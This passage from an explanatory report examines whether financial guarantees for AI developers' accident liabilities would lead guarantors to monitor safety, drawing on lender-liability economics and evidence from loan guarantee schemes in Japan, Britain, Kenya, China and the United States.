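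A guarantor covering the higher layer has less incentive to monitor overall because it rarely has to pay. Suppose there is a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident above $22 billion, and only a tenth of those accidents exceed $110 billion. Monitoring that halves the chance of both saves a guarantor covering the low layer about $50 million a year, but one covering the high layer only $5 million. To justify $50 million a year of monitoring, the guarantor covering the high layer would have to lose $100 billion in each accident above $110 billion.

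A high layer also gives the guarantor no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe outright, because a catastrophe exhausts the low layer as well. It does give the guarantor more reason to stop moderate accidents from growing, and it focuses the guarantor's attention on larger accidents. Accidents below $110 billion account for nine-tenths of the low-layer guarantor's expected payments, so it will study those first.

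### The case against unlimited exposure

If larger stakes lead to more monitoring, removing the cap on the guarantee seems the obvious way to strengthen monitoring. Economists examined a similar idea in the 1990s, after US courts held some banks liable for cleaning up their borrowers' pollution.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making a lender more liable can lead to more accidents. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, explain why. The lender in Pitchford's model cannot see what precautions the owner takes. Competition leaves it no spare profit to pay damages from, so it has to charge the firm more. It can collect the extra charge only if there is no accident, because an accident leaves the firm with nothing. The owner has less reason to be careful because avoiding an accident now leaves them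 with less, while an accident still costs them everything.

The importance of Pitchford's objection depends on how large the lender's charge is relative to what the owner has to lose. With a 1 percent annual chance of an accident, a lender exposed to a $10 billion loss would need to charge about $100 million a year to break even. That is less than 1 percent of what an accident would take from a developer with $12 billion, but half of what it would take from a start-up worth $200 million. Unlimited exposure to a $1 trillion accident would cost about $10 billion a year, leaving the richer developer with only about $2 billion to lose. The objection is therefore serious for unlimited guarantees and thinly funded firms, but hardly applies to a $10 billion guarantee for a rich developer.

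Pitchford concluded that partial liability, or an equivalent rule requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money, works best. Victims can also recover more from the lender under partial liability than under the minimum-investment rule. Boyer and Laffont report that total liability in the model should equal the owner's wealth plus the firm's current profit. They object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If the lender can insist on an owner rich enough to cover an accident, the conflict between paying victims and preventing accidents disappears.

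Other economists questioned the assumption about competition. Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, cite Balkenborg, who showed that greater liability becomes more useful when the lender has most of the bargaining power, and Lewis and Sappington, who found that greater liability can help when accidents vary in severity. According to edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies*, British researchers thought that lenders facing little competition might cut interest rates to get borrowers to invest more in care. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that deep pockets and bargaining power weaken the perverse effect.

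For AI, it therefore matters who the guarantor is. A parent that owns all of a developer has all the bargaining power and doesn't need to charge more for its own money, so Pitchford's argument barely applies. Outside investors competing to fund a popular developer look more like Pitchford's lenders. Hiriart and Martimort find that exposing a backer to larger losses achieves nothing if the firm has most of the bargaining power and keeps the gains from the deal whatever its safety record.

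A more basic difference is also that Pitchford's lender never monitors. Tirole (2009), in *From Pigou to Extended Liability*, describes it as a conduit for money that the government could instead collect from firms through a fund. Tirole argues that if such a fund is possible, making a third party liable helps only when that party knows more about the firm than the government does. Pitchford's result is therefore a good argument against choosing a guarantor that can't see what the developer is doing, but a weak one against exposing a well-informed guarantor to large losses.

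### When the guarantor cannot see the precautions

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994) centers its model on what the guarantor knows. A bank finances a firm's project over two periods. The firm has no money of its own, but it can make an effort in the first period to lower the chance of an accident in the second. The damage from an accident would exceed anything the firm could earn.

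If the bank can see both profits and precautions, full liability gives the best result. Without liability, the bank asks for precautions only to protect the repayments it would lose in an accident. When it bears the whole harm, it insists on all the precautions that are worth their cost.

If the bank can't see the firm's profits, the firm can hide some of them. The bank counts the hidden profits as a loss, even though they still benefit somebody, so it already lends cautiously. Full liability makes it reject projects that would be worthwhile for society, and the authors find that partial liability does better.

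Precautions are harder to secure when the bank cannot observe them. It cannot order the firm to take them, and it cannot threaten a firm that has nothing to lose, so it has to offer a reward for avoiding an accident. The reward adds to the cost of care, and the bank will offer it only if its own liability is high enough. But if the liability is too high, the project no longer makes a profit and the bank refuses to fund it. Sometimes the liability needed to produce care is too high, and in that case Boyer and Laffont suggest combining liability with a subsidy for the investment.

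This problem is severe when accidents are rare. In the example of a $50 million precaution that lowers the risk by half a percentage point, a firm with no money of its own would need a $10 billion reward to take it. The bank would almost always have to pay this reward, since accidents are rare even without the precaution. With these figures, Boyer and Laffont's formula implies that the bank would offer the reward only if its liability were nearly $2 trillion, which is nearly twice the harm from a $1 trillion accident.

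A $10 billion stake can make a guarantor pay for a $50 million precaution if it can observe whether the developer takes it. If the developer has no assets and the guarantor cannot observe its precautions, no realistic stake would make the guarantor pay the reward needed to get the developer to take the same precaution. A developer with $12 billion in assets needs no reward, because it already expects to save $60 million a year by taking the precaution. A guarantee may therefore be a poor substitute for requiring the developer to keep substantial assets.

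The guarantor also has to be willing to sign. With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident, unlimited liability costs nearly $5 billion a year in expected payments. A backer that expects to gain $2 billion a year from the developer would refuse those terms, while a $10 billion cap would cost it only $50 million a year. Refusal is the right outcome if the project's expected harm exceeds its total benefits. Boyer and Laffont are concerned with projects where the backer ignores the benefits to others.

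Tirole adds that a parent that has to pay for its subsidiary's accident may close healthy businesses or default on its own obligations. Tirole finds that making other companies liable is least attractive when the event that creates the liability also weakens their businesses. That seems likely for chip suppliers and cloud companies, since a major AI accident could reduce demand for their products just as they had to pay. These are good reasons to limit what a guarantor owes, but none of them means that a lower cap would make it monitor more closely.

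### The developer's own care

A guarantee could also make the developer less careful, because someone else would bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of insurance for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less, because an accident would no longer cost it $200 million. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can observe care and to none if it can't.

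A guarantee that covers only the shortfall mostly avoids this problem. The guarantor pays nothing until the developer has spent its own $12 billion, so the developer's stake is as large as before.

The risk is greater if victims can collect from the guarantor first. Suppose a court awards $8 billion, which the developer could have paid, and the guarantor pays it instead. If the guarantor has recourse, it recovers the $8 billion from the developer, which loses as much as it would have without the guarantee. If the guarantor has given up recourse, the developer loses nothing and has little financial reason to avoid accidents of that size. Recourse matters much less if the accident bankrupts the developer.

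Recourse keeps the developer's stake at its original level but cannot raise it above what the developer owns. A risk-based fee can add to that stake, because the developer pays the fee before any accident and can lower it by being careful. Such a fee could have given the judgment-proof developer in the earlier example more reason to act. That developer skipped a $300 million precaution against a 1 percent risk because it expected to save only $120 million.

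With a $10 billion guarantee, a fair fee would be $100 million a year without the precaution and nothing with it. Taking the precaution would save the developer $220 million, which is still less than the precaution's cost. Raising the cap to $18 billion would increase the saving to $300 million, just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. In general, the guarantor's and developer's combined stakes must be large enough to justify the precaution. With a flat fee, the developer would save only its original $120 million, however high the cap.

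If the parent wholly owns the developer, fees and recourse only move money within the group. The parent already bears both losses, so it would compare the $300 million with its combined expected saving of $220 million. Whether the subsidiary's managers make the same comparison depends on the budget and bonuses the parent gives them.

A risk-based fee works only for precautions the guarantor can observe. Trout lists three tools insurers use against moral hazard, which are individually priced premiums, monitoring, and making the customer bear part of each loss. He notes that higher coverage limits increase the moral hazard insurers must overcome. In *Extended liability for environmental accidents*, Hutchinson and van 't Veld (2005) found that when firms take both visible and hidden care, making a third party liable can force the full cost of accidents onto the firm and its partners without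 producing the best levels of care. An AI developer might respond to a guarantor's fee by buying better locks for its data center, which an auditor can inspect, while doing little to make its researchers follow up strange test results.

The developer might also fear failure less if it expects the guarantor to rescue it. *Environmental Risks* studies banks that cannot commit in advance to whether they will refinance a borrower, and finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance after an accident. A guarantor that would owe $10 billion if the developer collapsed might likewise prefer to put in $6 billion to keep it running. If the developer's owners expected to keep their shares in a rescue, they would have less to lose from an accident than the developer's $12 billion. The guarantee could prevent this by requiring them to give up their shares before the guarantor puts in any money.

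## Does a partial guarantee keep bank lenders watching their borrowers?

When a government guarantees bank loans to small businesses, it usually leaves the bank with a share of any loss, often around 20 percent, so that the bank keeps checking its borrowers. In Japan and Britain, fully guaranteed loans have generally defaulted more often than partially guaranteed ones. This fits that reasoning, but weaker borrowers and looser rules may explain much of the difference. Banks that arrange large corporate loans also seem to keep monitoring after they sell most of their share, so their stake in the loan can't be their only reason to monitor.

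### What a 20 percent share is worth

Suppose a bank lends £100,000, and spending £500 on checks would cut the chance of default from 5 percent to 4 percent. If a default wipes out the whole loan, the checks save £1,000 in expected losses, so a bank without a guarantee will pay for them. The checks save the bank only £200 with an 80 percent guarantee and nothing with a full guarantee, so in both cases it skips them.

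The bank's retained share plays the same role here as the guarantor's stake in the monitoring condition. A bank that bears 20 percent of the loss keeps a fifth of its ordinary incentive to check borrowers. That is enough to justify a cheap check that catches many bad loans, but not enough to justify a thorough one. A larger share would make the bank more careful, but would also lead it to turn away more of the businesses the scheme exists to help. The usual 20 percent is a compromise between those aims, and the arithmetic gives no particular reason to choose it.

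The best-known argument about protected lenders is the "lazy banks" model in Manove, Padilla and Pagano's *Collateral versus Project Screening* (2001). Banks supply cheap credit, but they can also screen projects and refuse to fund those likely to fail, which spares the entrepreneur and everyone else the cost of failure. Manove and colleagues show that when the law protects creditors strongly, banks may offer too much cheap credit and screen too little. A bank that can seize a factory worth more than its loan gets its money back whether or not the factory's new product sells, so it has little reason to find out whether anyone wants the product.

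In that model, collateral from the borrower protects the bank, whereas under a state guarantee the taxpayer covers the bank's loss. An owner who has pledged a factory still has a strong reason to avoid default, but a guarantee puts no more of the owner's property at risk. The lazy-bank argument may therefore apply even more strongly to full state guarantees, though the model doesn't show this.

Argentiero (2009) compared Italian provinces to test whether banks that held more collateral per euro lent also employed fewer staff per euro lent, as the lazy-bank theory predicts. It found no such trade-off for long-term or short-term loans. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the number of employees is a crude measure of screening when most bank staff do other things.

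### Full and partial cover in Japan

Japan's public guarantees traditionally covered the whole loan. In October 2007, a "responsibility-sharing system" took effect that left banks with 20 percent of the loss on many new loans, according to Zenshinhoren, the national federation of the country's credit guarantee corporations. Other loans kept full cover, so researchers could compare the two groups.

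*Information Asymmetry in SME Credit Guarantee Schemes* (Saito and Tsuruta, 2014) uses data on individual banks to test whether guarantees make banks careless or tempt them to put their riskiest customers into the scheme. If either is true, guarantee corporations should have to repay loans in the borrowers' place at a higher rate for banks that make more of their loans with guarantees.

The heaviest users had more failures, and the link was stronger for loans with 100 percent cover than for loans with 80 percent. According to a VoxEU column on the results, the link at 100 percent was statistically significant for every type of bank, while the link at 80 percent was positive but not significant. Saito and Tsuruta concluded that the lender's 20 percent share eases the problem but does not eliminate it.

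The evidence that leaving banks a share of the loss helps is stronger than the evidence that a problem remains. A positive but statistically insignificant link at 80 percent cover is consistent with banks still being a little careless, but it could also arise by chance if they were not careless at all.

The comparison also doesn't show what the banks were doing wrong. A bank with full cover might stop watching its borrowers, or it might watch them closely, identify the ones heading for trouble, and move those loans into the scheme at the taxpayer's expense. Both would raise the failure rate, but only the first is a lapse in monitoring. Some of the link may not come from the banks' behavior. Banks in a declining region would tend to use more guarantees and see more failures. And if officials offered full cover mainly to firms already in difficulty, those loans would have done worse under any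 guarantee.

### Britain's pandemic loans

In 2020 the British government ran a fully guaranteed loan scheme and a partly guaranteed one at the same time. The Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme (CBILS) opened in March with 80 percent cover, and banks had to judge whether each business was viable. *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) reports that approval took several weeks on average and that banks rejected many applicants. The government responded in May with Bounce Back loans, which carried full cover and usually reached the borrower within two days.

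The table combines the rules that Wilson and Kacer describe with results up to June 30, 2025, from the UK government's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025).

| | Bounce Back | CBILS |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loan covered | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| Largest loan | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Lender's checks | Basic fraud and money-laundering checks only | Assessment of whether the business was viable |
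| Total lent | £46.48 billion | £25.83 billion |
| Loans on which the guarantee had paid out | 25.8 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Loans that lenders suspected of fraud | £1.88 billion (4 percent) | £0.06 billion (0.2 percent) |

Losses on Bounce Back loans have continued to grow. Ross and Kehoe (2026), in *Boris Johnson’s government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable*, put the cost to taxpayers at £11.9 billion by December 2026. The amount of suspected fraud has hardly changed. The UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), published in June, still put it at just under £1.9 billion. By then, the government had paid lenders £1.6 billion on the loans suspected of fraud.

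Bounce Back borrowers were smaller and often weaker businesses, so some of the gap would have appeared under any guarantee. Wilson and Kacer tried to remove that part. They matched about one million loans to company records and compared businesses with similar credit scores, loan sizes, sales and directors. Bounce Back loans still had about three times the odds of default and about 160 times the odds that the lender would report a default as fraud. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so tripling the odds of a 10 percent risk raises it to 25 percent.)

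The figure of 160 partly reflects who applied to each scheme, which company records can't fully capture. Some businesses that banks turned down for CBILS probably went on to get Bounce Back loans, and a fraudster choosing between the schemes would prefer the one that required no proof of turnover.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the government changed the credit checks as well as the level of cover. It told Bounce Back lenders not to assess credit at all. Ross and Kehoe quote a bank executive who remembered the official message as "get these done, get these out, cut corners". A bank that assessed its borrowers would have been ignoring its instructions, so the comparison does not show what a fully covered bank would do if it were free to choose.

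Wilson and Kacer also found 1,904 pandemic loans, worth £76 million, to companies that could not have qualified. Of these companies, 1,122 had dissolved before the pandemic and 782 were set up after the government announced the scheme. A lender could have caught every one by checking the public company register, at almost no cost. But the big high-street banks turned away only 28 percent of such applicants, and the newer "challenger" banks only 22 percent. Haste probably explains some of this, but a bank with its own money at risk would surely have checked more of them.

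After all of these loans defaulted, the high-street banks reported 14 percent of theirs as fraud and the challenger banks reported 1.4 percent. Wilson and Kacer estimate that challenger banks missed about 2,500 frauds among all their defaults, worth some £70 million. Lenders that had followed the rules could claim on the guarantee whether or not a loan was fraudulent, so investigating cost them money and earned them little.

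That incentive may explain why both groups reported so little, but not the tenfold difference between them. The banks' ability to monitor and their wish to grow also mattered. The high-street banks had fraud teams and years of customer records, which most challengers lacked. The challengers also had a reason to lend freely, because a Bounce Back loan let them win a new customer at no credit risk.

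Full cover came with some conditions. By June 2025 the government had removed its guarantee from 13,694 Bounce Back loans worth £483 million because the lender had broken the scheme's terms or made a data error, such as entering a loan twice. The threat of losing the guarantee gives a bank good reason to follow the rules, but none to look for problems the rules don't mention.

A later British scheme suggests that partial cover may not be enough to produce good loans. The Recovery Loan Scheme covered 80 percent of each loan at first and 70 percent from January 2022. According to the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that runs these schemes, the guarantee had paid out on 27.1 percent of the scheme's loans by June 2026. That is slightly more than the Bounce Back figure a year earlier, even though lenders had up to 30 percent of each loan at stake.

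The scheme looks better by value, since payouts came to 9.7 percent of the amount lent, compared with 24 percent for Bounce Back. Lenders also flagged only 92 of the scheme's loans as suspected fraud. Leaving banks with a share of the losses may do more to keep out fraudsters than to prevent ordinary business failures, which they often can't foresee and which became more likely when interest rates rose after 2021.

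Full cover may still have been the right choice. Wilson and Kacer cite an official evaluation's estimate that between 158,000 and 669,000 borrowers might have closed permanently without the pandemic schemes. Ross and Kehoe report that the head of the British Business Bank warned ministers about fraud and credit risk before the Bounce Back scheme opened, but the ministers prioritised speed.

### Two conflicting studies from Kenya

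The Kenya Bankers Association published two working papers in 2026 that reach opposite conclusions about how loan guarantees affect defaults. Ochenge, in *MSME partial credit guarantees in Kenya*, examined 28,356 guaranteed loans made to small businesses between 2013 and 2024 and found that higher coverage reduced defaults, especially in risky sectors such as agriculture and community services. Muli, Ndwiga and colleagues, in *Credit guarantee schemes and MSME financing in Kenya*, studied 2,398 businesses in a single scheme and found that higher coverage made default more likely, a statistically significant moral hazard effect. The effect was particularly strong in agriculture, one of the sectors where Ochenge found the greatest benefit.

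Ochenge has by far the larger sample, but the main difficulty is that nobody assigned the coverage at random, and more loans can't fix that. A guarantor may offer its best terms to banks with good records, whose loans would default less often anyway. Higher coverage could also reduce defaults if banks pass on the benefit as lower interest, because smaller payments are easier for borrowers to keep making.

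A bank could therefore monitor less and still see fewer defaults. Ochenge's result challenges the simple claim that more cover means worse loans, but it provides little evidence about monitoring either way. It also does not contradict the Japanese findings about full cover, because it concerns partial guarantees, under which every bank still had something to lose.

### What banks do when they monitor

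Defaults are an indirect measure of monitoring, but Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021), in *Bank monitoring*, observed monitoring directly in syndicated loans. In these loans, several lenders fund one large loan, and a lead bank arranges it and usually deals with the borrower. Banks typically asked the borrower for information at least once a month. In about 20 percent of loans, they also visited the business or paid an outsider to value its assets.

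Gustafson and colleagues found more monitoring where the lead bank had stronger incentives and where the information was more valuable. Banks also monitored more when a borrower's finances got worse. These findings are the most direct support for the idea behind the retained share, although a lead bank may also choose to keep more of a loan that it already expects to monitor closely.

Banks act on what they learn from monitoring borrowers. *Bank Monitoring with On‐Site Inspections* (2026) uses records of construction loans, which banks pay out in stages as the building goes up. Banks refused more of the borrower's payment requests after a bad inspection report. They also inspected more often when the local economy weakened or when they were in financial trouble themselves. Weak banks may inspect more because they are less able to absorb another loss.

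Evidence on loan sales, however, casts doubt on the idea that a lead bank monitors because it owns part of the loan. If that were the reason, investors should insist that the bank keep its share. Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, in *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?*, found that lead banks tend to keep their shares of loans held by other banks, but often sell them within days when the buyers are institutional investors such as funds. They found no evidence that these sales were associated with worse performance.

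An earlier version of the paper, *The Myth of the Lead Arranger's Share*, made a stronger claim. It reported that lead banks sold their whole stake in more than half of term loans and 70 percent of institutional loans, and that the loans they sold performed better than the ones they kept. The current version drops the word "myth" and makes the more modest claim. This is probably wise, because loans that banks can sell quickly may be safer to begin with, and safe loans can perform well even if nobody monitors them.

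Banks also have reasons to keep watching a borrower after selling the loan. Blickle and colleagues suggest that other loans to the same borrower, the risk of being stuck with a loan before the sale goes through, and concern for reputation may all take the place of a retained share. In the earlier version, the bank still had other exposure to the borrower in 63 percent of complete sales. The University of Florida (2024) describes related research by one of its own academics, which found that banks kept monitoring risky borrowers closely after selling most of a loan, even when their remaining share no longer seemed to justify the cost.

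Reputation matters because a lead bank wants to sell the next loan to the same investors. Lin and Paravisini (2011), in *What's Bank Reputation Worth?*, studied what happened to lead banks when a borrower they were supposed to be watching turned out to have committed fraud. Those banks then had to fund more of their later loans themselves. The total supply of credit still fell, which suggests that a bigger stake only partly made up for the lost trust.

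These studies suggest that a retained share of the loss gives a bank one good reason to monitor its borrowers, but a bank with a reputation to protect may need a smaller share. The Bounce Back lenders had no money at risk, no investors to impress and a government telling them to hurry, so they had very little reason to examine their borrowers closely.

### From a lender's share to a guarantor's cap

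The lending evidence applies most directly to lenders that finance AI developers. Broadcom, for example, fully guarantees some lenders' loans for Anthropic's chips. Those lenders are in much the same position as Bounce Back lenders, except that they need to be sure Broadcom can pay.

The evidence is much less informative about a guarantor with a cap, because a bank bears 20 percent of any loss, whatever its size. If £70,000 of a CBILS loan is unpaid at the end, the bank loses £14,000, and if £100,000 is unpaid, it loses £20,000. The bank can never lose more than a fifth of the loan, but the total loss can't exceed the loan either, so the bank has a reason to reduce every possible loss. A capped guarantor saves nothing by limiting harm beyond its cap, so the closest match to the bank's share is a guarantee that covers an uncapped percentage of the damages.

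Banks also have advantages that a guarantor of accident damages might lack. They see many defaults, so they can learn which warning signs matter, while a guarantor may not see any catastrophe before the first one it has to pay for. A construction lender can withhold the next payment, but a guarantor that has signed for ten years has no similar leverage unless the contract provides it. A guarantor that supports only one developer also has no future deals to protect, so concern for its reputation may do less to keep it monitoring when its stake is small.

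In the British schemes, the government was the guarantor. It had the whole £46 billion of Bounce Back lending at risk, far more than any bank, but it left the checking to lenders that would lose nothing if borrowers defaulted. That stake was clearly not enough to make the government watch the borrowers, though a private guarantor would not have had a pandemic to deal with and might have been more careful with its own money.

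## Do guarantors themselves watch the firms they guarantee?

Some guarantors apparently do monitor the firms they guarantee. In China's corporate bond market, guaranteed bonds defaulted much less often than other bonds, and the gap was wider where the guarantor had more to lose. That supports the idea that a larger stake leads to closer monitoring, although some guarantors may have prevented defaults by rescuing firms instead of monitoring them. Guarantors that hold good collateral have less reason to care how a borrower behaves. Owners who guarantee their own firms' loans seem to default less, but they are controlling their own conduct rather than monitoring someone else's.

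### Guaranteed bonds in China

A company's bonds may have thousands of holders, each with too little at stake to pay for an investigation that would mostly benefit the others. Bond markets share this problem with the AI case, but bank lending doesn't. If anyone watches the bond issuer closely, it will probably be the guarantor.

*The value of guarantor monitoring* (Gao, Huang and Mo, 2026) followed Chinese corporate bonds from 2009 to 2019. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a bond that has not yet defaulted will do so in the next period. Guaranteed bonds had a 58 percent lower risk of default than unguaranteed ones. If 2 percent of unguaranteed bonds defaulted in a year, about 0.84 percent of similar guaranteed bonds would.

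A guarantor could produce this result by turning away weak issuers and never checking on the rest. To test for that, Gao and colleagues used a Heckman selection model. It first estimates which bonds get a guarantee, then checks whether the unobserved factors that make a guarantee more likely also make default less likely. They found no evidence that guarantors systematically chose safer issuers, and the link between guarantees and fewer defaults remained after the correction.

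Gao and colleagues conclude in their abstract only that the effect "cannot be fully attributed to pre-issuance screening". This caution is sensible because a Heckman correction is most reliable when some factor affects whether a bond gets a guarantee but does not otherwise affect whether it defaults, and such factors are hard to find.

Guarantors might even have taken on riskier issuers than average, in which case the 58 percent figure would understate what they achieved. Zhang, Gao and Jiao (2018), in *Moral Hazard Effects of Corporate Bond Guarantee Purchases*, found that Chinese issuers with lower credit ratings were more willing to buy guarantees. Guaranteed bonds also paid investors more interest than unguaranteed bonds with the same rating. But ratings leave out a lot, and a guarantor might well pick the soundest of the low-rated firms.

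The most relevant finding is that guarantees had a stronger effect when the guarantor had more at stake, either because its portfolio was concentrated or because a single bond made up a large share of everything it had promised to pay. The effect was also stronger after an issuer's finances worsened, after a rating downgrade and after other defaults in the area. This timing is consistent with guarantors paying closer attention once trouble appears, but it could also reflect guarantors having chosen issuers that were better at surviving trouble.

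Gao and colleagues measured a guarantor's exposure relative to its other commitments, whereas the monitoring condition depends only on amounts of money. Under that condition, a possible $10 billion loss justifies the same spending on monitoring whichever company bears it. The Chinese result suggests that how badly the loss would hurt the guarantor may also matter. If so, a company of Alphabet's size would give a $10 billion cap less attention than would a company for which it was the largest risk.

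### Monitoring or rescue?

When an issuer runs short of cash, its guarantor may lend it the money for the next interest payment. A parent has a particular reason to do this, because a subsidiary's default can make it harder for the whole group to borrow. Such rescues could be common. Zhang and colleagues studied Chinese corporate bonds backed by a guarantee or collateral between 2008 and 2014. In 88 percent of cases the support came from another company, which could be the issuer's parent or a business partner, and in only 5 percent from a specialized guarantee company.

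A successful rescue would appear in the data as a bond that didn't default. A guarantor with more at risk also has more reason to attempt a rescue, so the finding about exposure could be due to rescues, monitoring or both.

The issuers' behavior is more helpful evidence. Gao and colleagues found that firms with guarantors were less prone to overinvest or take on excessive debt. Rescues alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern, since a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Cautious firms may find it easier to get a guarantor, but the finding is still the study's best sign that guarantors changed what issuers did.

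Guaranteed bonds also carried fewer protective covenants, promises such as a limit on further borrowing. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantor's monitoring replaces the covenants. This is weaker evidence, because investors who expect the guarantor to pay would ask for fewer covenants even if the guarantor never monitored the issuer.

Whether a guarantor monitors a firm or rescues it matters much more to accident victims than to bondholders, because a rescue pays bondholders everything they are owed. A backer could keep an AI developer solvent by putting in money after an accident, and the victims would collect more, but the accident would still have happened. Only the part of the 58 percent that came from better conduct is relevant to preventing harm, and the figure doesn't isolate that part.

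Even that part may not fully apply to AI developers. The Chinese guarantees worked best when a company's accounts already showed signs of a coming default, as they usually do. An AI developer could have a catastrophic accident without any such signs in its accounts, even in its most profitable year.

Chinese investors seem doubtful about guarantees from within a corporate group. *How do credit rating agencies and bond investors react to credit guarantees?* examined China's municipal corporate bonds, which are issued by companies owned by local governments. Rating agencies typically upgraded a bond whether or not its guarantor was related to the issuer, but only unrelated guarantors reduced the cost of borrowing. Investors may have expected related companies to get into trouble together, or to help each other even without a guarantee.

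Giving a guarantee also raised the guarantor's own financing costs. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Altieri and co-authors that a parent's existing bonds lost considerably more value when the parent guaranteed a subsidiary's debt than when it issued a new bond itself. Lenders evidently regard the guarantee as a real liability. This gives the guarantor another reason to monitor only if lenders also charge it less when the guaranteed firm becomes safer.

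### Guarantors protected by collateral

*Does Informal Finance Help Formal Finance?* (Dybvig, Shan and Tang, 2011) gives a less flattering picture. It uses the records of one of China's three largest loan guarantee firms to analyze 1,052 guaranteed loans, mostly to small businesses, from 2006 to mid-2009. The guarantor's officers could visit a borrower's workplace, inspect its operations and talk to its managers. They combined their own judgments with accounting data, the size and length of the loan and the value of the collateral to produce a risk score, which determined the guarantee fee. The bank assessed the borrower separately and set the interest rate.

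Banks tended to charge higher interest rates to borrowers that the guarantor considered safer. The banks judged risk better, since borrowers with higher rates defaulted more often, while the guarantor's scores didn't predict default at all. The extra information the guarantor had collected apparently didn't help it judge risk.

Dybvig and colleagues blame the collateral. After a default, the guarantor had to pay most of the bank's loss, but it could seize and sell whatever the borrower had pledged. Suppose it guaranteed 90 percent of a loan of 1 million yuan and held collateral worth 800,000 yuan, which is about the usual proportion in the sample. It would pay the bank 900,000 yuan and recover 800,000, for a net loss of 100,000. The bank would also lose 100,000 yuan, on the unguaranteed part of the loan, so the two would have the same stake even though the guarantor covered 90 percent of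 the loan.

The paper calls this the "lazy guarantor" problem, after the lazy-bank model of Manove and colleagues. Officers gave lower risk scores to borrowers who pledged more collateral, which makes sense if they were considering the guarantor's losses rather than the borrower's chance of failure. The paper concludes that the guarantor mainly served to get around a ceiling on bank interest rates, because its fee raised the total price of a risky loan.

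Only 15 of the loans defaulted, far too few to show that the scores were useless. The scores also recorded what officers believed before the bank made the loan. If the guarantor then watched its riskiest borrowers and kept them from defaulting, the scores would have failed to predict default because the monitoring worked. The default rate was 1.4 percent, which the authors thought was below the industry average. They also found that the capability of the officer handling a loan helped predict default, so the guarantor's staff may have made some difference.

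*Outsourcing Bank Loan Screening* (Shan, Tang and Wang, 2025), which shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, is much more favorable to guarantors. It argues that they can investigate small borrowers more cheaply than banks can, and reports that a guarantor's risk measure does predict losses from default. The two results may be compatible. Losses depend on the value of the collateral as well as on the chance of default, so a score that relies heavily on collateral could predict losses well and defaults badly. Still, the later paper makes it hard to treat the lazy guarantor as established. Both papers also contain more evidence on how guarantors choose borrowers than on what they do afterwards.

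*A Loan-level Investigation of Chinese Credit Guarantee (2020)* studied another large private guarantor, in Guangdong province, which sometimes shared the risk of a loan with the bank. When the guarantor bore the risk alone, it charged higher fees, took more collateral and insisted on shorter loans. Banks could choose which loans to share, so the loans the guarantor covered alone were probably riskier. Shorter loans help with monitoring because the borrower has to ask for a new loan sooner. The higher fees and extra collateral compensate the guarantor for the risk without requiring it to learn more about the borrower. Every contract in the sample also gave recourse to the personal property of the borrower's controlling shareholder.

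Collateral would create the same problem in a guarantee for AI damages. If a guarantor with a $10 billion cap took $8 billion of collateral from the developer, its net stake would be $2 billion. In the earlier example, monitoring was worth its cost only with a stake of $10 billion, so this guarantor would not monitor. Victims would also lose, because they could otherwise have claimed the $8 billion. Nvidia's lease guarantee has a similar structure on a smaller scale, since its partner's escrow covers more than half of what Nvidia promised.

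Lenient creditors can also reduce what a guarantor stands to lose. *Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain* reports that Chinese banks lent more to guarantors that had defaulted, which helped them recover.

### Parent guarantees in US bank lending

Guarantees are also common among larger borrowers in the United States. *Third-Party Credit Guarantees and the Cost of Debt* (Beyhaghi 2021) uses confidential Federal Reserve data on about 149,000 corporate loans that the country's largest banks made between 2012 and 2018. Legal entities separate from the borrower fully guaranteed 42 percent of the loans, which accounted for 36 percent of the money lent. In the loans where Beyhaghi checked the guarantor's identity by hand, it was most often the borrower's parent.

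Beyhaghi compared guaranteed and unguaranteed loans that the same bank made to the same firm in the same quarter. A simple comparison of all guaranteed and unguaranteed loans would be misleading, because riskier firms are more likely to need a guarantee. The table gives the differences after adjusting for features such as the loan's size, length and collateral.

| Outcome | Average loan | Difference for guaranteed loans |
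|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 3.29 percent | 0.12 percentage points lower |
| Bank's estimate of the share it would lose in a default | About 36 percent | 0.8 points lower |
| Chance of falling at least 30 days behind on payments | 2.6 percent | 2.5 points lower |

The last result implies that borrowers hardly ever fell behind on guaranteed loans. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the true effect could be much smaller.

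Comparing loans to the same firm deals well with selection, but it hides most of what monitoring would achieve. If a parent stopped its subsidiary from spending recklessly, both loans would become safer and the difference between them would not change. The comparison does pick up which loan gets paid first, since a parent liable for only one of the loans has an obvious reason to keep that one up to date. Beyhaghi acknowledges that a guarantee may also make the firm's other loans safer, and so describes the estimates as lower bounds.

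The order in which a developer pays its debts could matter to people harmed by its AI. A backer that guaranteed the developer's rent but not its accident damages would want the developer to pay the rent first.

Beyhaghi also compared types of guarantor, using only loans without collateral. Guarantees from US government agencies, which made the loans almost riskless for the bank, lowered the interest rate by 2.5 percentage points. Corporate guarantees lowered it by 0.29 points, and personal guarantees had no significant effect. Beyhaghi argues that a bank can count on a parent for extra monitoring, because the parent owns the borrower and knows it well. That is plausible, but the interest rates don't test it, since a bank would also charge less simply because the parent had money.

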